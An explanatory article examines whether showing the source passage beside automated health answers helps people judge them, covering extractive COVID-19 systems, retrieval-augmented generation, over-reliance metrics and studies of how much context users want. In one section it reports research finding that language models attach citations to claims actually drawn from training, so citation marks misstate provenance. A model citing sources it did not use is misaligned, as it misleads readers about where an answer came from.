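# Showing the source passage with an automated health answer: does it help people judge whether the answer is right?

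## What is shown when a health answer comes with its source?

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of pages. Answers to health questions usually come from a text, such as a research paper, a clinical guideline, a hospital handbook or a web page. Many systems show part of that text beside the answer, or at least link to it, so that people can judge whether to believe the answer. How well they can judge depends on how the system produced the answer and how much of the source it shows, both of which vary considerably between systems.

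Some systems copy a phrase from a document. Others run a search and then have a language model write new sentences from the results, which is harder to follow than copying.

### Copying an answer out of a paper

In 2020 the White House and several research groups released CORD-19, a collection of scientific papers on COVID-19 and related coronaviruses that soon held more than 200,000 articles. Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, hosted a contest to build tools for searching it. A team at the University of the Basque Country won one of the ten tasks with a system that copies its answers from the articles. *Automatic Evaluation vs. User Preference in Neural Textual Question Answering*, by Otegi, Campos and colleagues, describes the system's five steps, from receiving a question to displaying the answer.

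1. The system drops every paper whose title and abstract contain no name for COVID-19. This removes papers that deal only with SARS or MERS.
2. It splits the remaining papers into paragraphs and indexes the words in each one. An abstract counts as a single paragraph.
3. For each question it ranks the paragraphs with BM25F, a standard formula that rewards a paragraph for containing the question's words, and keeps the best 20. (The team split or simplified long questions by hand before this step.)
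4. A machine reader goes through the 20 paragraphs one at a time. A machine reader is a model that takes a question and a text and marks the words in the text that answer the question.
5. If more than 85% of the 20 paragraphs yield no answer, the system shows nothing. Otherwise it shows the best answers it has.

The machine reader is a version of SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text. It extracts its answer from the paragraph instead of composing one. For each position, it computes how likely the answer is to start there and how likely it is to end there. The best pair of positions determines the answer span, the exact words it extracts. The reader can also return "No answer". The Basque team trained it for this task on two general, non-medical collections of questions and marked answers, first SQuAD 2.0 and then QuAC.

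The 85% rule is crude because it counts blank paragraphs without checking whether the others agree. With 20 paragraphs, 18 blanks are enough to suppress the answer, so a question needs at least three paragraphs that aren't blank. Three paragraphs with three different incubation periods would pass. Still, the rule spares users some bad answers, as intended, and a more precise rule is hard to find. The Korea University group behind covidAsk, another COVID-19 system from 2020, tried to set a minimum score for answers but found the scores too inconsistent from one question to the next. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2020) report in *Answering Questions on COVID-19 in Real-Time* that a top answer with a low score was often correct.

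On the Basque screen, each answer appears with the source paper's title, link, journal and date. Below these is the paragraph the answer came from, with up to three candidate answers shaded in orange, the better ones darker. According to the paper describing the system, it shows five answers per question, but the sample screen in that paper's appendix has three. The display shows a lot even by current standards, because the user sees the answer, the surrounding text and the source's details without clicking on anything.

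Dark orange shading marks a phrase that the machine reader scores highly as an answer to the question. The colour doesn't reflect the quality of the study, though readers can easily assume it does. No step in the pipeline assesses quality, since BM25F matches words and the machine reader matches a question to a phrase. The pipeline therefore treats a report on four patients the same as a trial with four thousand if both contain the same sentence.

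The machine reader also made many mistakes. On a test set of 2,019 questions that biomedical experts had written and answered, it reproduced the expert's exact words in 7.5% of cases. A version without the QuAC training scored 28.7%. Part of that difference is an artefact of exact matching, which penalises long answers. In a small test by the team, people preferred the longer answers. These scores are from 2020, and current models are far stronger. But a system of this kind will always give some wrong answers, and users have to rely on the paragraph on the screen to catch them.

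### From a bare phrase to the whole paper

Designers call the text around an answer its context, and the amount can run from nothing to the entire document. Lin, Quan and colleagues (2003), in *What Makes a Good Answer?*, cut this range into four levels for a user study at MIT, and the levels remain a handy way to describe a screen:

- the exact answer alone;
- the answer with the sentence it came from;
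- the answer with the paragraph it came from, the sentence highlighted;
- the answer with the whole document, the sentence highlighted.

The Basque system shows the source paragraph. covidAsk puts the source sentence in bold and highlights the answer phrase within it in yellow. It also underlines biomedical terms, which link to reference databases, and gives the title, date and authors when available.

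One of covidAsk's own sample results shows what a full sentence adds to a phrase. In the top-ranked sentence for the query "COVID-19 risk factors", researchers cautioned that one observation was not enough to show that cancer patients were more likely than others to catch COVID-19. A reader shown only the words "patients with cancer" would have taken cancer for an established risk factor. The full sentence prevents that mistake, but it opens with a reference to "this observation", which the reader could identify only from the preceding text. The second-ranked sentence, from a different paper, states that cancer patients are at increased risk of *severe* COVID-19. The two sentences are compatible, since catching a disease is different from becoming very ill with it, but nobody could work that out from two phrases alone.

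A system can only offer context from the text it searches. covidAsk indexed only abstracts, on the reasoning that they contain most of a paper's key information. Abstracts give a paper's conclusions, but details such as who was excluded from the study tend to be in the methods section, which covidAsk did not index.

Provenance, as distinct from context, is information on where an answer came from, such as the paper's title, journal, date and link. Some writers, such as Peng and Feng (2026) in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, also include the whole history of a piece of content and who has handled it. A screen can show plenty of provenance and little context, or the reverse. Levy, Mo and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Domain Question-Answering for COVID-19 and Other Emergent Domains*, describe another COVID-19 system they built, which first shows the user a list of journals and dates. The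 user must expand an entry to see the article's title and the passage, with the answers in red. Someone who reads only the list learns where and when the evidence was published but doesn't see the evidence itself.

The source's name and the passage also help readers check different things. The name helps them judge whether the source is reliable, but even a respected journal's name doesn't show that the system copied the right phrase from the article. Readers can check that by seeing whether the passage contains the answer, though the passage itself could come from an unreliable source.

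### When the system writes the answer itself

An answer copied from its source is convenient to check because it is certain to appear there word for word. With retrieval-augmented generation, the exact wording may not appear in the source, because a language model writes the answer, usually with citations, from texts that a search step has found.

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things had similar lists. It did the same with the question and fetched the five or ten chunks that lay closest. A language model then received the question together with a chunk and wrote an answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted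 sum over the fetched chunks *z*:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the weight the search gives to a chunk, and the second is the probability that the model would write this answer given that chunk. Because the sum runs over all the chunks, an answer that is fairly likely under several of them can have the highest total probability without having a single source.

An answer can be correct even when none of the passages the system fetched contains it. On one standard test, Lewis and colleagues looked at the questions for which no fetched text contained the right answer. A system that can only copy from the text would score zero on these. Theirs got 11.8% right, by piecing together clues or by drawing on what the model had learned in training. This improves accuracy, but it makes those answers harder to check against their source, because no fetched passage contains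 them.

Current medical systems mostly put the retrieved texts in the model's instructions and tell it to stick to them. The instructions in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) are typical. They tell the model to answer only from the numbered documents, cite each claim by number, and reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents don't contain enough evidence. This last instruction serves the same purpose as the Basque team's 85% rule, but it relies on a written request instead of a count.

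Models do not always answer from the passages they are given. To test this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took questions that a model had answered with, say, a date, changed that date to a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages, and asked again. A model relying on the passages would now give the false date, so if it repeated the original, that date must have come from training. Across six small open models answering general-knowledge questions, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from training, and the rate rose when the false date was further from the true one. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims that did come from the passages.

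None of these questions were about health, and the models are much smaller than those behind commercial products, so the percentages may not carry over. The test does show that a citation mark is not a record of where the words came from. Abbas and colleagues consider this a serious defect even when the cited passage agrees with the answer. It probably matters less for a patient, because a passage that really supports the answer is evidence for it, however the model produced the answer. The problem arises when the model's training and the passage disagree, because the citation then leads to a text that doesn't match the answer.

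The patient needs the source passage to support the answer, meaning that the passage states or implies what the answer says. An answer copied from the source is usually supported, but not always, as the cancer example shows. Answers the system writes itself can lack support entirely. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of medical statements were unsupported even when the model had web search.

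Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of its search results, display sources very differently from the Basque screen. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces Google's description of the process. The model receives snippets from the ranked search results and may run related searches to find more. It writes a response from these, and the system then links to pages that support the response. The links appear as small icons in the text, as cards, or as a carousel with site names, site logos and article titles. These all give provenance, but to see the passage itself, a user has to open the page and find the relevant lines.

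Some research links answers to their sources in finer detail. *GenProve* (2026) sets a task in which the system must list the source sentences behind each sentence of its answer and label how each one relates to the answer. A display built on this would make an answer written in the system's own words nearly as easy to check as one copied from the source, provided the links are correct.

### Three checks

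A user who reads the source passage still has three separate things to check: whether the passage supports the answer, how far the study or page behind it justifies believing what the passage says, and whether the evidence applies to them.

Peng and Feng, in a conceptual paper on AI health information, divide the questions slightly differently. They ask first whether the source exists, then whether it supports the specific claim, and then whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. Their last question combines evidence quality with personal fit. It is better to assess these separately, because a source can fail on one and not the other, and judging each requires different information.

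In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman with advanced kidney disease asks a system what helps with leg cramps at night. The system answers "magnesium, 300 mg a day" and shows a paragraph from a medical journal paper below, with the answer highlighted: "Leg cramps at night are common and distressing. In our patients, magnesium, 300 mg a day, relieved them within two weeks."

The first check passes easily. The passage is about the right complaint and it contains the answer, dose included.

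The second check fails because all eleven patients in the paper took magnesium. Cramps of this kind come and go, so without a comparison group nobody can tell whether these patients would have felt better after two weeks anyway.

The third fails too, and more dangerously. The eleven participants were healthy adults under fifty, whose kidneys could clear surplus magnesium from the blood. Her kidneys do not work well, so magnesium can build up to a harmful level. Even a large and careful trial in healthy adults would not have shown that this dose was safe for her.

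If she sees only the answer, she can check nothing. If she also sees the source sentence or paragraph, she can make the first check, and the answer passes. The number of patients and their ages are in the methods section, so she would need the whole document and would need to know what to look for. The document may not mention the danger to people with kidney disease at all, since there is no particular reason to discuss it in a study of healthy adults. Provenance might help a little if the title contained the words "case series" and she knew that this means a description of some patients with no comparison group. A conscientious reader who checks everything the paragraph allows could easily become more confident in advice that might harm her.

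System builders have tried to do some of this work for the user, with mixed results. To favour better evidence, the covidAsk team tried ranking papers higher if they were recent or came from journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Both changes lowered the system's scores on the team's test questions, so the team left them out, and readers still had to judge the quality of the evidence themselves. Impact factor is in any case a crude measure of a single study's soundness. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026) describes a system for transplant patients that tries to make its advice fit the reader by answering only from one transplant centre's handbook. It cites the relevant section, and if the handbook doesn't cover the question, it replies "NOT ADDRESSED" and adds no general transplant advice. A patient of that centre can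 be fairly sure that the advice matches local practice, but it may still not suit a patient who also has, say, diabetes.

### Why designers expected provenance to help

The covidAsk team called it essential to give users the document behind each answer, because the answer alone might not be enough and people would want to look further. *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?* (Kell, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) developed that idea into an argument focused on doctors.

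Primary care doctors have about one question for every two patients. They pursue only half of these questions, and usually spend less than three minutes on each. Few clinics used automated systems that could answer immediately, and Kell and colleagues thought a likely reason was that clinicians could not readily trust the output. Their example is a doctor who asks which antibiotic to use for a urinary tract infection and gets the reply "trimethoprim 200mg". The reply may be reasonable, but it comes with no source, and they write that an answer is "only as reliable as the source from which it was extracted". It also leaves out the patient's age, kidney function and the resistance of local bacteria, any of which could change the choice of drug. Before acting on the answer, the doctor needs to see that somebody has considered these things.

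On this account, a reliable answer needs a trustworthy and recent source, accurate transcription by the system, and content that fits the clinical situation and the place. These requirements are much the same as the three checks. Kell and colleagues then examined nine existing medical systems and datasets. Nearly all supplied some source text to back their answers, but none took account of the doctor's local circumstances, dealt with conflicting evidence, or conveyed uncertainty. The systems of the time therefore helped a doctor with only the first check.

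Kell and colleagues wanted the system to do more than show a passage. It was also meant to rank guidelines and systematic reviews (studies that gather all the research on a question) above case reports, and to be open about gaps. In one mock-up, a doctor in Nottingham asks about bone scans for men on a long-term prostate cancer drug. The best match is a guideline from a hospital in the Wirral, in another region, shown with a note that local and national guidelines are missing. Another mock-up concerns spinal manipulation for headaches, where one review favours the treatment and two find the evidence inconclusive. The system lists all three and makes no recommendation. If it had shown only a well-chosen passage from the favourable review, the passage would have fully supported the answer, but the doctor would have had no sign that the evidence was disputed.

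The argument presents provenance both as a way to get clinicians to trust these systems and as a way for them to verify answers. These aims can conflict, because a source display that made people more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong, would increase trust and use without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Designers still expect sources to help people check answers. *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) describes a system that shows users the retrieved evidence with a citation for each sentence, partly so that experts can verify the output. Kell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their criteria still needed empirical testing in real clinical practice.

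## How can a study tell whether showing the source helped?

A study that measures only how willing people are to use a system can't show whether sources help them check its answers. Researchers studying source displays ask people which display they prefer or how much they trust the system, count how often they open the sources, test whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones, or look at the decisions they make later. Preferences, trust ratings and clicks are the easiest to collect, but all can rise while people's judgment stays the same or gets worse. Most of the experiments that show this used general-knowledge questions, and none tested answers to patients' health questions.

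### Preference, trust and clicks

Asking people what they like, as the 2003 MIT study of context did, is a fair way to learn what they want on a screen but a poor way to learn what helps them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The AI explained its advice by either listing the ingredients it had recognised or showing four similar plates. People preferred and trusted the lists, but they were better at noticing the AI's errors when they saw the plates. Helpfulness ratings have a similar weakness. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that these ratings reflected large differences in performance between displays but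 not most of the smaller ones.

Ratings can also make a display look worse than it is. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictitious AI. Half of the answers were wrong. When a bare wrong answer came with three links, people rated its justification higher (3.90 on a seven-point scale, against 2.81 without the links) and felt surer of their own final answers. But they agreed with the wrong answers less often, 68.2% of the time instead of 78.2%. Someone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the links made wrong answers more convincing.

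Clicks measure behaviour, but they show only that someone opened a page. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source ended up with the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were offered sources but didn't open one. The sources may not explain this difference, because participants chose whether to click, and the more careful ones might have done better anyway.

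More clicking can also mean that people trust the system less. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that, among people checking an AI's verdicts on factual claims, those who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more, though the link was fairly weak. When the passage is already on the screen, as in the Basque system, there is nothing to click. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking clicks to supplement measures of what people do with the answer, which seems about right.

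### Two acceptance rates

To measure error detection directly, a researcher shows people answers already known to be right or wrong and asks them to accept or reject each one. This gives two rates:

- right-answer acceptance rate, R = right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown
- wrong-answer acceptance rate, W = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

W is the rate of over-reliance, or accepting wrong answers, and 1 − R is the rate of under-reliance, or rejecting right ones. Someone who judged every answer correctly would have an R of 100% and a W of zero.

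Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on why people rely on machines too much, which they call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse. In one case of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In a case of disuse, paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, though many studies blur the two. A person may trust a system but be too busy to use it, or distrust it but use it because there is no alternative.

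Appropriate reliance now usually means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. This takes more than trust that matches the system's average performance. Lee and See call that match calibration and distinguish it from specificity, the degree to which trust changes with the system's performance from one function or moment to the next. A patient who knows that nine answers in ten are right is well calibrated, but still can't tell which one to reject. A source passage is supposed to help the patient identify the wrong answer.

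Researchers don't agree on how to score appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten judged people by their final decisions, much as R and W do. Another ten used a stricter method, in which participants answer the question themselves, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. The researcher looks only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right, and counts how often a person who was wrong switched to the AI's right answer and how often a person who was right held out against the AI's wrong one. (The remaining two studies scored whether the AI's influence was good or bad for the decision.)

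The stricter method, which asks people for their own answer first, helps account for those who accept an answer only because they already knew it. But it works poorly for health questions. Someone who asks whether a drug is safe with their kidney disease often has no first answer, and forcing them to guess changes the task. Adding a comparison group that sees the same answers without sources solves most of the problem, since both groups should start with about the same knowledge.

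### Why one overall score can mislead

Many studies report a single figure, the share of judgments that were correct. An invented example shows what this can hide. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. Without the source passage, users accept 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With the passage, those shares rise to 97% and 75%. The table gives the average results for this system and for one that is right only half the time.

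| Right answers out of 100 | Passage shown? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | No | 76.5 | 4 | 80.5 | 6 |
| 90 | Yes | 87.3 | 2.5 | 89.8 | 7.5 |
| 50 | No | 42.5 | 20 | 62.5 | 30 |
| 50 | Yes | 48.5 | 12.5 | 61 | 37.5 |

With the better system, showing the passage raises correct judgments from 80.5 to 89.8 out of 100 because users become more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, and most answers are right. They now accept 7.5 wrong answers instead of 6. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would score 90, slightly better than users who saw the passage. With the weaker system, the same change in behaviour lowers the score from 62.5 to 61.

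If *p* is the share of answers that are right, the share of correct judgments is:

pR + (1 − p)(1 − W)

In the example, the passage adds 12 percentage points to R and 15 to W, so it raises the total only if 12*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*). That happens when the system is right more than about 56% of the time. If the system is right less often than that, the same display lowers the total for the same users.

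The total also counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which in medicine they rarely are. With the better system, which is right 90% of the time, showing the passage prevents 10.8 rejections of right answers for every 1.5 wrong answers it leads people to accept. If accepting a wrong answer does more than 7.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, showing the passage does more harm than good, even with this system. A difference that large seems plausible for a question about a child's dose of paracetamol.

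Real experiments have produced this pattern. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when Theta added an explanation but no links, agreement rose from 67.2% to 78.2% for right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on several kinds of data, found that explanations improved the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the better overall score as a sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

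An overall score can also hide an important benefit. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) gave people answers to general-knowledge questions with a passage that left out a fact they needed to check the answers. Adding a second passage with the missing fact reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47% and hardly changed agreement with right answers. Because only three in ten answers were wrong, the overall score rose just from 73% to 77%, which was not statistically significant.

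A study should therefore report R and W separately, along with how often the system was right. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 studies they reviewed reported how often people agreed with the AI overall, which combines R and W. In the example with 90 right answers, overall agreement rises from 82.5% to 94.8%, but that rise doesn't show whether people's judgment improved.

### Decisions made later

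Recording whether a reader accepts or rejects an answer works well when the answer is short, such as a date or a dose. It works less well for a chatbot's reply, which may run to several paragraphs, because a reader can believe one sentence, doubt the next and take away only the general idea. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should study what happens as a result of the reply, if necessary days or weeks later. They propose defining over-reliance as relying on the system and not getting the outcome one wanted.

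Measuring outcomes comes closer to what patients care about, but outcomes depend on luck as well as judgment. If the woman with kidney disease took the magnesium, her cramps might fade by themselves and her kidneys might cope for a while. Judged by the outcome, her reliance on the system would count as appropriate, although the advice was dangerous and she had no good reason to believe it. Such luck averages out in a study with enough participants and a comparison group. It might be more practical to have clinicians who know her case score her decision, such as whether she takes the tablets, asks a pharmacist first or leaves them alone.

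### Design choices that decide what a study can show

A study has to include enough wrong answers. If all the answers are right, W can't be calculated, and a display that makes people accept everything gets a perfect score. With a system that is right 90% of the time, a participant who judges 40 answers sees only four wrong ones. González, Kim and Warren and their colleagues all made half the answers wrong, which gives a better estimate of W but is far from ordinary use. Kim and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold for a more accurate AI. People who see many errors may grow warier, in which case R, W and any total calculated from them would not carry over to a better system.

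For health questions, researchers also have to decide what counts as a wrong answer. If they scored answers only by whether the passage supports them, they would mark the magnesium advice as right. If the woman then sensibly refused it, they would count her refusal as under-reliance.

Researchers may also remove passages that don't support the answer. González and colleagues dropped questions where the system had the right answer but an irrelevant passage, and Kim and colleagues' links all led to real and relevant pages. Such studies show what good sources can do, but they probably make source displays in general look more helpful than they are, given how many unsupported medical statements Wu and colleagues found. By contrast, in one condition Goyal and colleagues deliberately mixed in passages that were on topic but useless for checking the answer.

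To measure the effect of showing a source, a study needs a comparison group that doesn't see one. Warren and colleagues offered evidence to all their participants, who said they had used it in 67.8% of decisions, more often than anything else on the screen. Participants accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 35.7% of the time, but we don't know how often the same people would have accepted them without the evidence. The experiment therefore can't show that access to the evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully, as Warren and colleagues conclude, though they may be right.

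A study should penalize participants' mistakes, since reading a passage takes effort and people tend to avoid effort when nothing depends on it. González and colleagues paid participants 15 cents for each right answer they accepted, deducted 15 cents for each wrong one they accepted, and paid nothing for a rejection. Participants could therefore expect to earn the most by accepting any answer that was more likely right than wrong, which would be a reckless rule for medicines. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount regardless of how they did. Patients have more at stake than either group and may read more carefully, but nobody at home tells them to stop and judge each answer.

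Finally, it matters whether the source is on the screen or behind a link. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, so the links could have affected them only by being present. Warren and colleagues put the documents in boxes that opened inside the study window, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies they cite, people followed external links 10% to 28% of the time. The tasks differed too, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. The setting can also affect how often people look. When Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate of source clicking was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

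## How much of the surrounding text do people want to see?

In studies that asked, people mostly preferred about a paragraph of source text around an answer. But the evidence is thin, the main studies date from before 2025, and only some of them used medical questions. They also provide little information about whether people judge answers better when they see the amount of text they prefer.

### Students who could ask for more

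The most direct study is the one at MIT from 2003. Lin and colleagues recruited 32 students, all with a strong background in computer science and none with experience of question-answering systems. In the first part, each student judged the answers to 18 fairly obscure factual questions, such as who first reached the South Pole. (The nearest any of the published examples comes to health is a question about the active ingredient in Tylenol.)

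The student first saw only the answer and a label for its source, which was trusted (such as an encyclopedia), biased (such as a campaign group's website) or unknown (such as a personal homepage). The student could accept the answer, reject it or ask for more text. The first request showed the sentence the answer came from, the second showed the paragraph, and the third showed the whole document.

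Every answer came from the same encyclopedia, and the researchers assigned the fictitious labels at random, so any difference in behaviour was an effect of the label. When the source was labelled "trusted", students asked for less than a paragraph on average and accepted nearly 98% of the answers. When it was labelled as biased or unknown, they wanted at least a paragraph and accepted about 90%, with almost no difference between those two labels.

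One word on the screen had changed both how far the students read and what they accepted, yet in interviews they said they "didn't care all that much" where an answer came from. After the experiment, they also rated the reliability of the source as less important than they had before it, and the amount of context as more important. What people say matters to them is evidently not a safe guide to what influences them, and this caution applies to all the preference studies.

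The system in this experiment never made a mistake, so the 98% and 90% are right-answer acceptance rates, and the study has no wrong-answer acceptance rate. All of the rejections, about one in ten for the less trusted labels, were cases of under-reliance. A student who opened the paragraph and then accepted the answer may have checked it carefully or may only have found the encyclopedia text reassuring, and the record would be the same either way. Lin and colleagues defend the design by pointing out that the best systems of the time could already answer over 80% of such questions. But that leaves up to a fifth of the answers wrong, and context is supposed to help people catch these errors.

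The study also can't show whether seeing a paragraph rather than a sentence made students more willing to accept a right answer. Students chose how much to read, and the ones who kept asking for more were presumably the ones who had doubts.

In the second part, students used the system to complete eight tasks as quickly as they could, and this time the researchers set how much text they saw for each task. Half the tasks had a single question, and the rest had three to five related ones, such as Marilyn Monroe's real name, her date and place of birth, and the date of her death. On these longer tasks, students who saw whole documents typed fewer than half as many queries as those who saw bare answers, because the document often contained the next answer too. They didn't finish significantly faster, probably because reading took up the time they saved on typing.

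This seems to be the study's best argument for showing context, though it is unrelated to catching errors. A patient who looks up a dose may also need to know what not to take with the drug, but may not think to ask, and wouldn't learn from the answer alone that there is more to know.

When asked at the end which display they liked best, the students most often chose the paragraph and least often the bare answer. They called the paragraph a "good size chunk of information" and often found the whole document too much. They complained that the single sentence added little. For example, if the question is about someone's birthday, the sentence may be "he was born on March 14, 1879", and the reader can't tell who "he" is.

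### Longer answers to medical questions

In 2020, Otegi and colleagues, the Basque team whose COVID-19 system displays the source paragraph under each answer, ran a preference test that varied the length of the answer rather than the text around it. They gave two annotators 50 items, each with the correct answer and the top answers from two versions of their machine reader. One version had the extra QuAC training and tended to extract longer phrases. The annotators picked the more suitable answer, or neither if the two were equally right or equally wrong. On average, they chose the longer-answer version 18.5 times, the other version once, and neither for the rest. They agreed with each other on 86% of the items.

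Automatic scoring had favoured the version that gave shorter answers. It matched the experts' exact words far more often, and it also did better on F1 (51.0 against 40.9), a score that gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the expert's answer, and recall is the share of the expert's words that appear in the system's. If the expert wrote "5 days" and the system extracted "median incubation period was 5 days", recall is 1 but precision is a third, so F1 is 0.5. The answer "5 days" would have scored 1. The longer answer is just as correct and more informative, so the annotators had reason to disagree with the scores.

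But we can learn little about patients from their choices, because they had the correct answer in front of them and a patient never does. Otegi and colleagues suggest that longer answers help users trust the system, since short facts are often impossible to check, but they measured neither trust nor checking. From the longer phrase in the example, a reader at least learns that the figure is a median and what it is a median of. But if the true figure were 12 days, the six-word answer would be as wrong as the two-word one, and it might well sound more authoritative.

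*Evaluation of the Clinical Question Answering Presentation* (Cao, Ely and colleagues, 2009) compared two versions of AskHERMES, an online system that answered clinicians' questions from the medical literature. One version returned its five best single sentences. The other returned its five best passages, each made up of one or more neighbouring sentences. Both versions were run on 20 questions drawn at random from 4,653 that clinicians had asked, and a physician scored each set of results from 0 (irrelevant) to 5 (a full answer).

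Passages averaged 1.15 and sentences averaged 0.55. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores were very poor. Passages scored higher on nine questions, sentences scored higher on three, and both scored zero on the other eight.

The comparison now carries more authority than it deserves. *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care*, a systematic review by Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024), reports that passages produced more relevant answers "as rated by clinicians". The only clinician was John Ely, a co-author of the original paper. The comparison is still one of the few tests of its kind, since only seven of the 79 studies in the review evaluated their system with users.

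The two versions also often showed different material, because one ranked passages and the other ranked individual sentences. One question asked how the Denver II, a screening test for child development, differs from the older Denver test. A useful passage discussed criticisms of the older test in one sentence and the improvements in Denver II in the next. Each sentence alone matched only half of the question and would have ranked low. The passages may have done better largely because the search worked better, and we can't separate that from any benefit of reading more context using the scores alone.

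Longer passages could also make the answer harder to find. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the sentence version put the answer first, while the passage version put it in the fourth passage, among barely relevant sentences. In 2012, *Usability survey of biomedical question answering systems* reported the same problem with AskHERMES, which often returned so much text that it defeated the purpose of a question-answering system. The survey found that another system, HONQA, answered requests for definitions with single sentences, which in many cases were clear enough that readers didn't need to open the source.

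Questions about doses may be riskier to answer with one sentence than other simple questions. When asked for the dose of the allergy drug Zyrtec for a three-year-old, the sentence version returned a report that children aged two to six had taken 5 mg daily for three weeks. Cao and colleagues point out that the sentence describes an experiment and does not necessarily give the recommended dose, a difference that a hurried parent could easily miss.

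### Why a sentence is often too little

The students' complaint about pronouns still applies to systems that cite single sentences. In *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The cited sentence contains the right year, but it doesn't say which reef it means, and it includes irrelevant text about climate change and pollution. They propose highlighting only the clause with the answer and the nearest earlier clause that names the subject. In their set of 800 hand-annotated examples, half needed text from more than one place, and a single whole sentence was the right amount in just 15%. They built the set to cover the difficult cases, so the proportions in ordinary use may be different.

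They report no test with readers, and the idea has an obvious danger for health answers. It keeps only the text needed to check whether the source supports the answer, so it could drop a clause restricting a finding to healthy adults, which is the clause a patient with kidney disease most needs to see.

Language models seem to do better with paragraphs too. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) had four models answer questions from long texts and cite their sources in units of different sizes, while keeping the total amount of cited text constant. The citations supported the answers best when the unit was a paragraph and worst when it was a sentence. Forcing the models to cite in small units reduced citation quality by 2% to 97% compared with the best unit size, with a median of 40%. The test involved no readers, but it gives designers a reason to show paragraphs apart from readers'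 preferences, because a paragraph is more likely to contain the support a reader is looking for.

People concerned about the effort of checking may want less than a paragraph. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them phone mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. The interviewees considered sources very important but worried about the work of verifying them, and they suggested direct excerpts or pull-quotes to reduce it. Such a small study of mock-ups can't establish how long an excerpt should be, but a paragraph that looked modest on a desktop computer in 2003 plausibly looks long on a phone.

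Highlighting can also reduce how much people have to read. The MIT paragraphs had the answer's sentence highlighted, so the students preferred a paragraph that was easier to use than a plain one. But highlighting also influences people's judgment. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Answer Interaction in Non-factoid Question Answering Systems*, asked online workers to mark the words that convinced them a passage was a good or bad answer. The workers' choices overlapped more with certain words when those words were already in bold blue type. A program had picked these words only because they began with a capital letter or were distinctive in the passage.

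### What a preference can establish

A consistent preference for paragraphs is a good reason to display them. People are more likely to use a screen they like, and a source passage can't help anyone who doesn't read it. But the preference does not show that people read the paragraph closely or judge the answer better afterwards.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of a health chatbot, participants tended to say they valued longer, more comprehensive answers, but they were also more likely to report scanning them for the relevant parts. The chatbot's questions about the person's situation sometimes came in the middle of these long answers. Even with a version that gave shorter answers, only one participant in ten answered such questions directly, and participants said they did not always notice them. People could miss a warning in the middle of a source paragraph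 in the same way, even if they had asked to see the paragraph.

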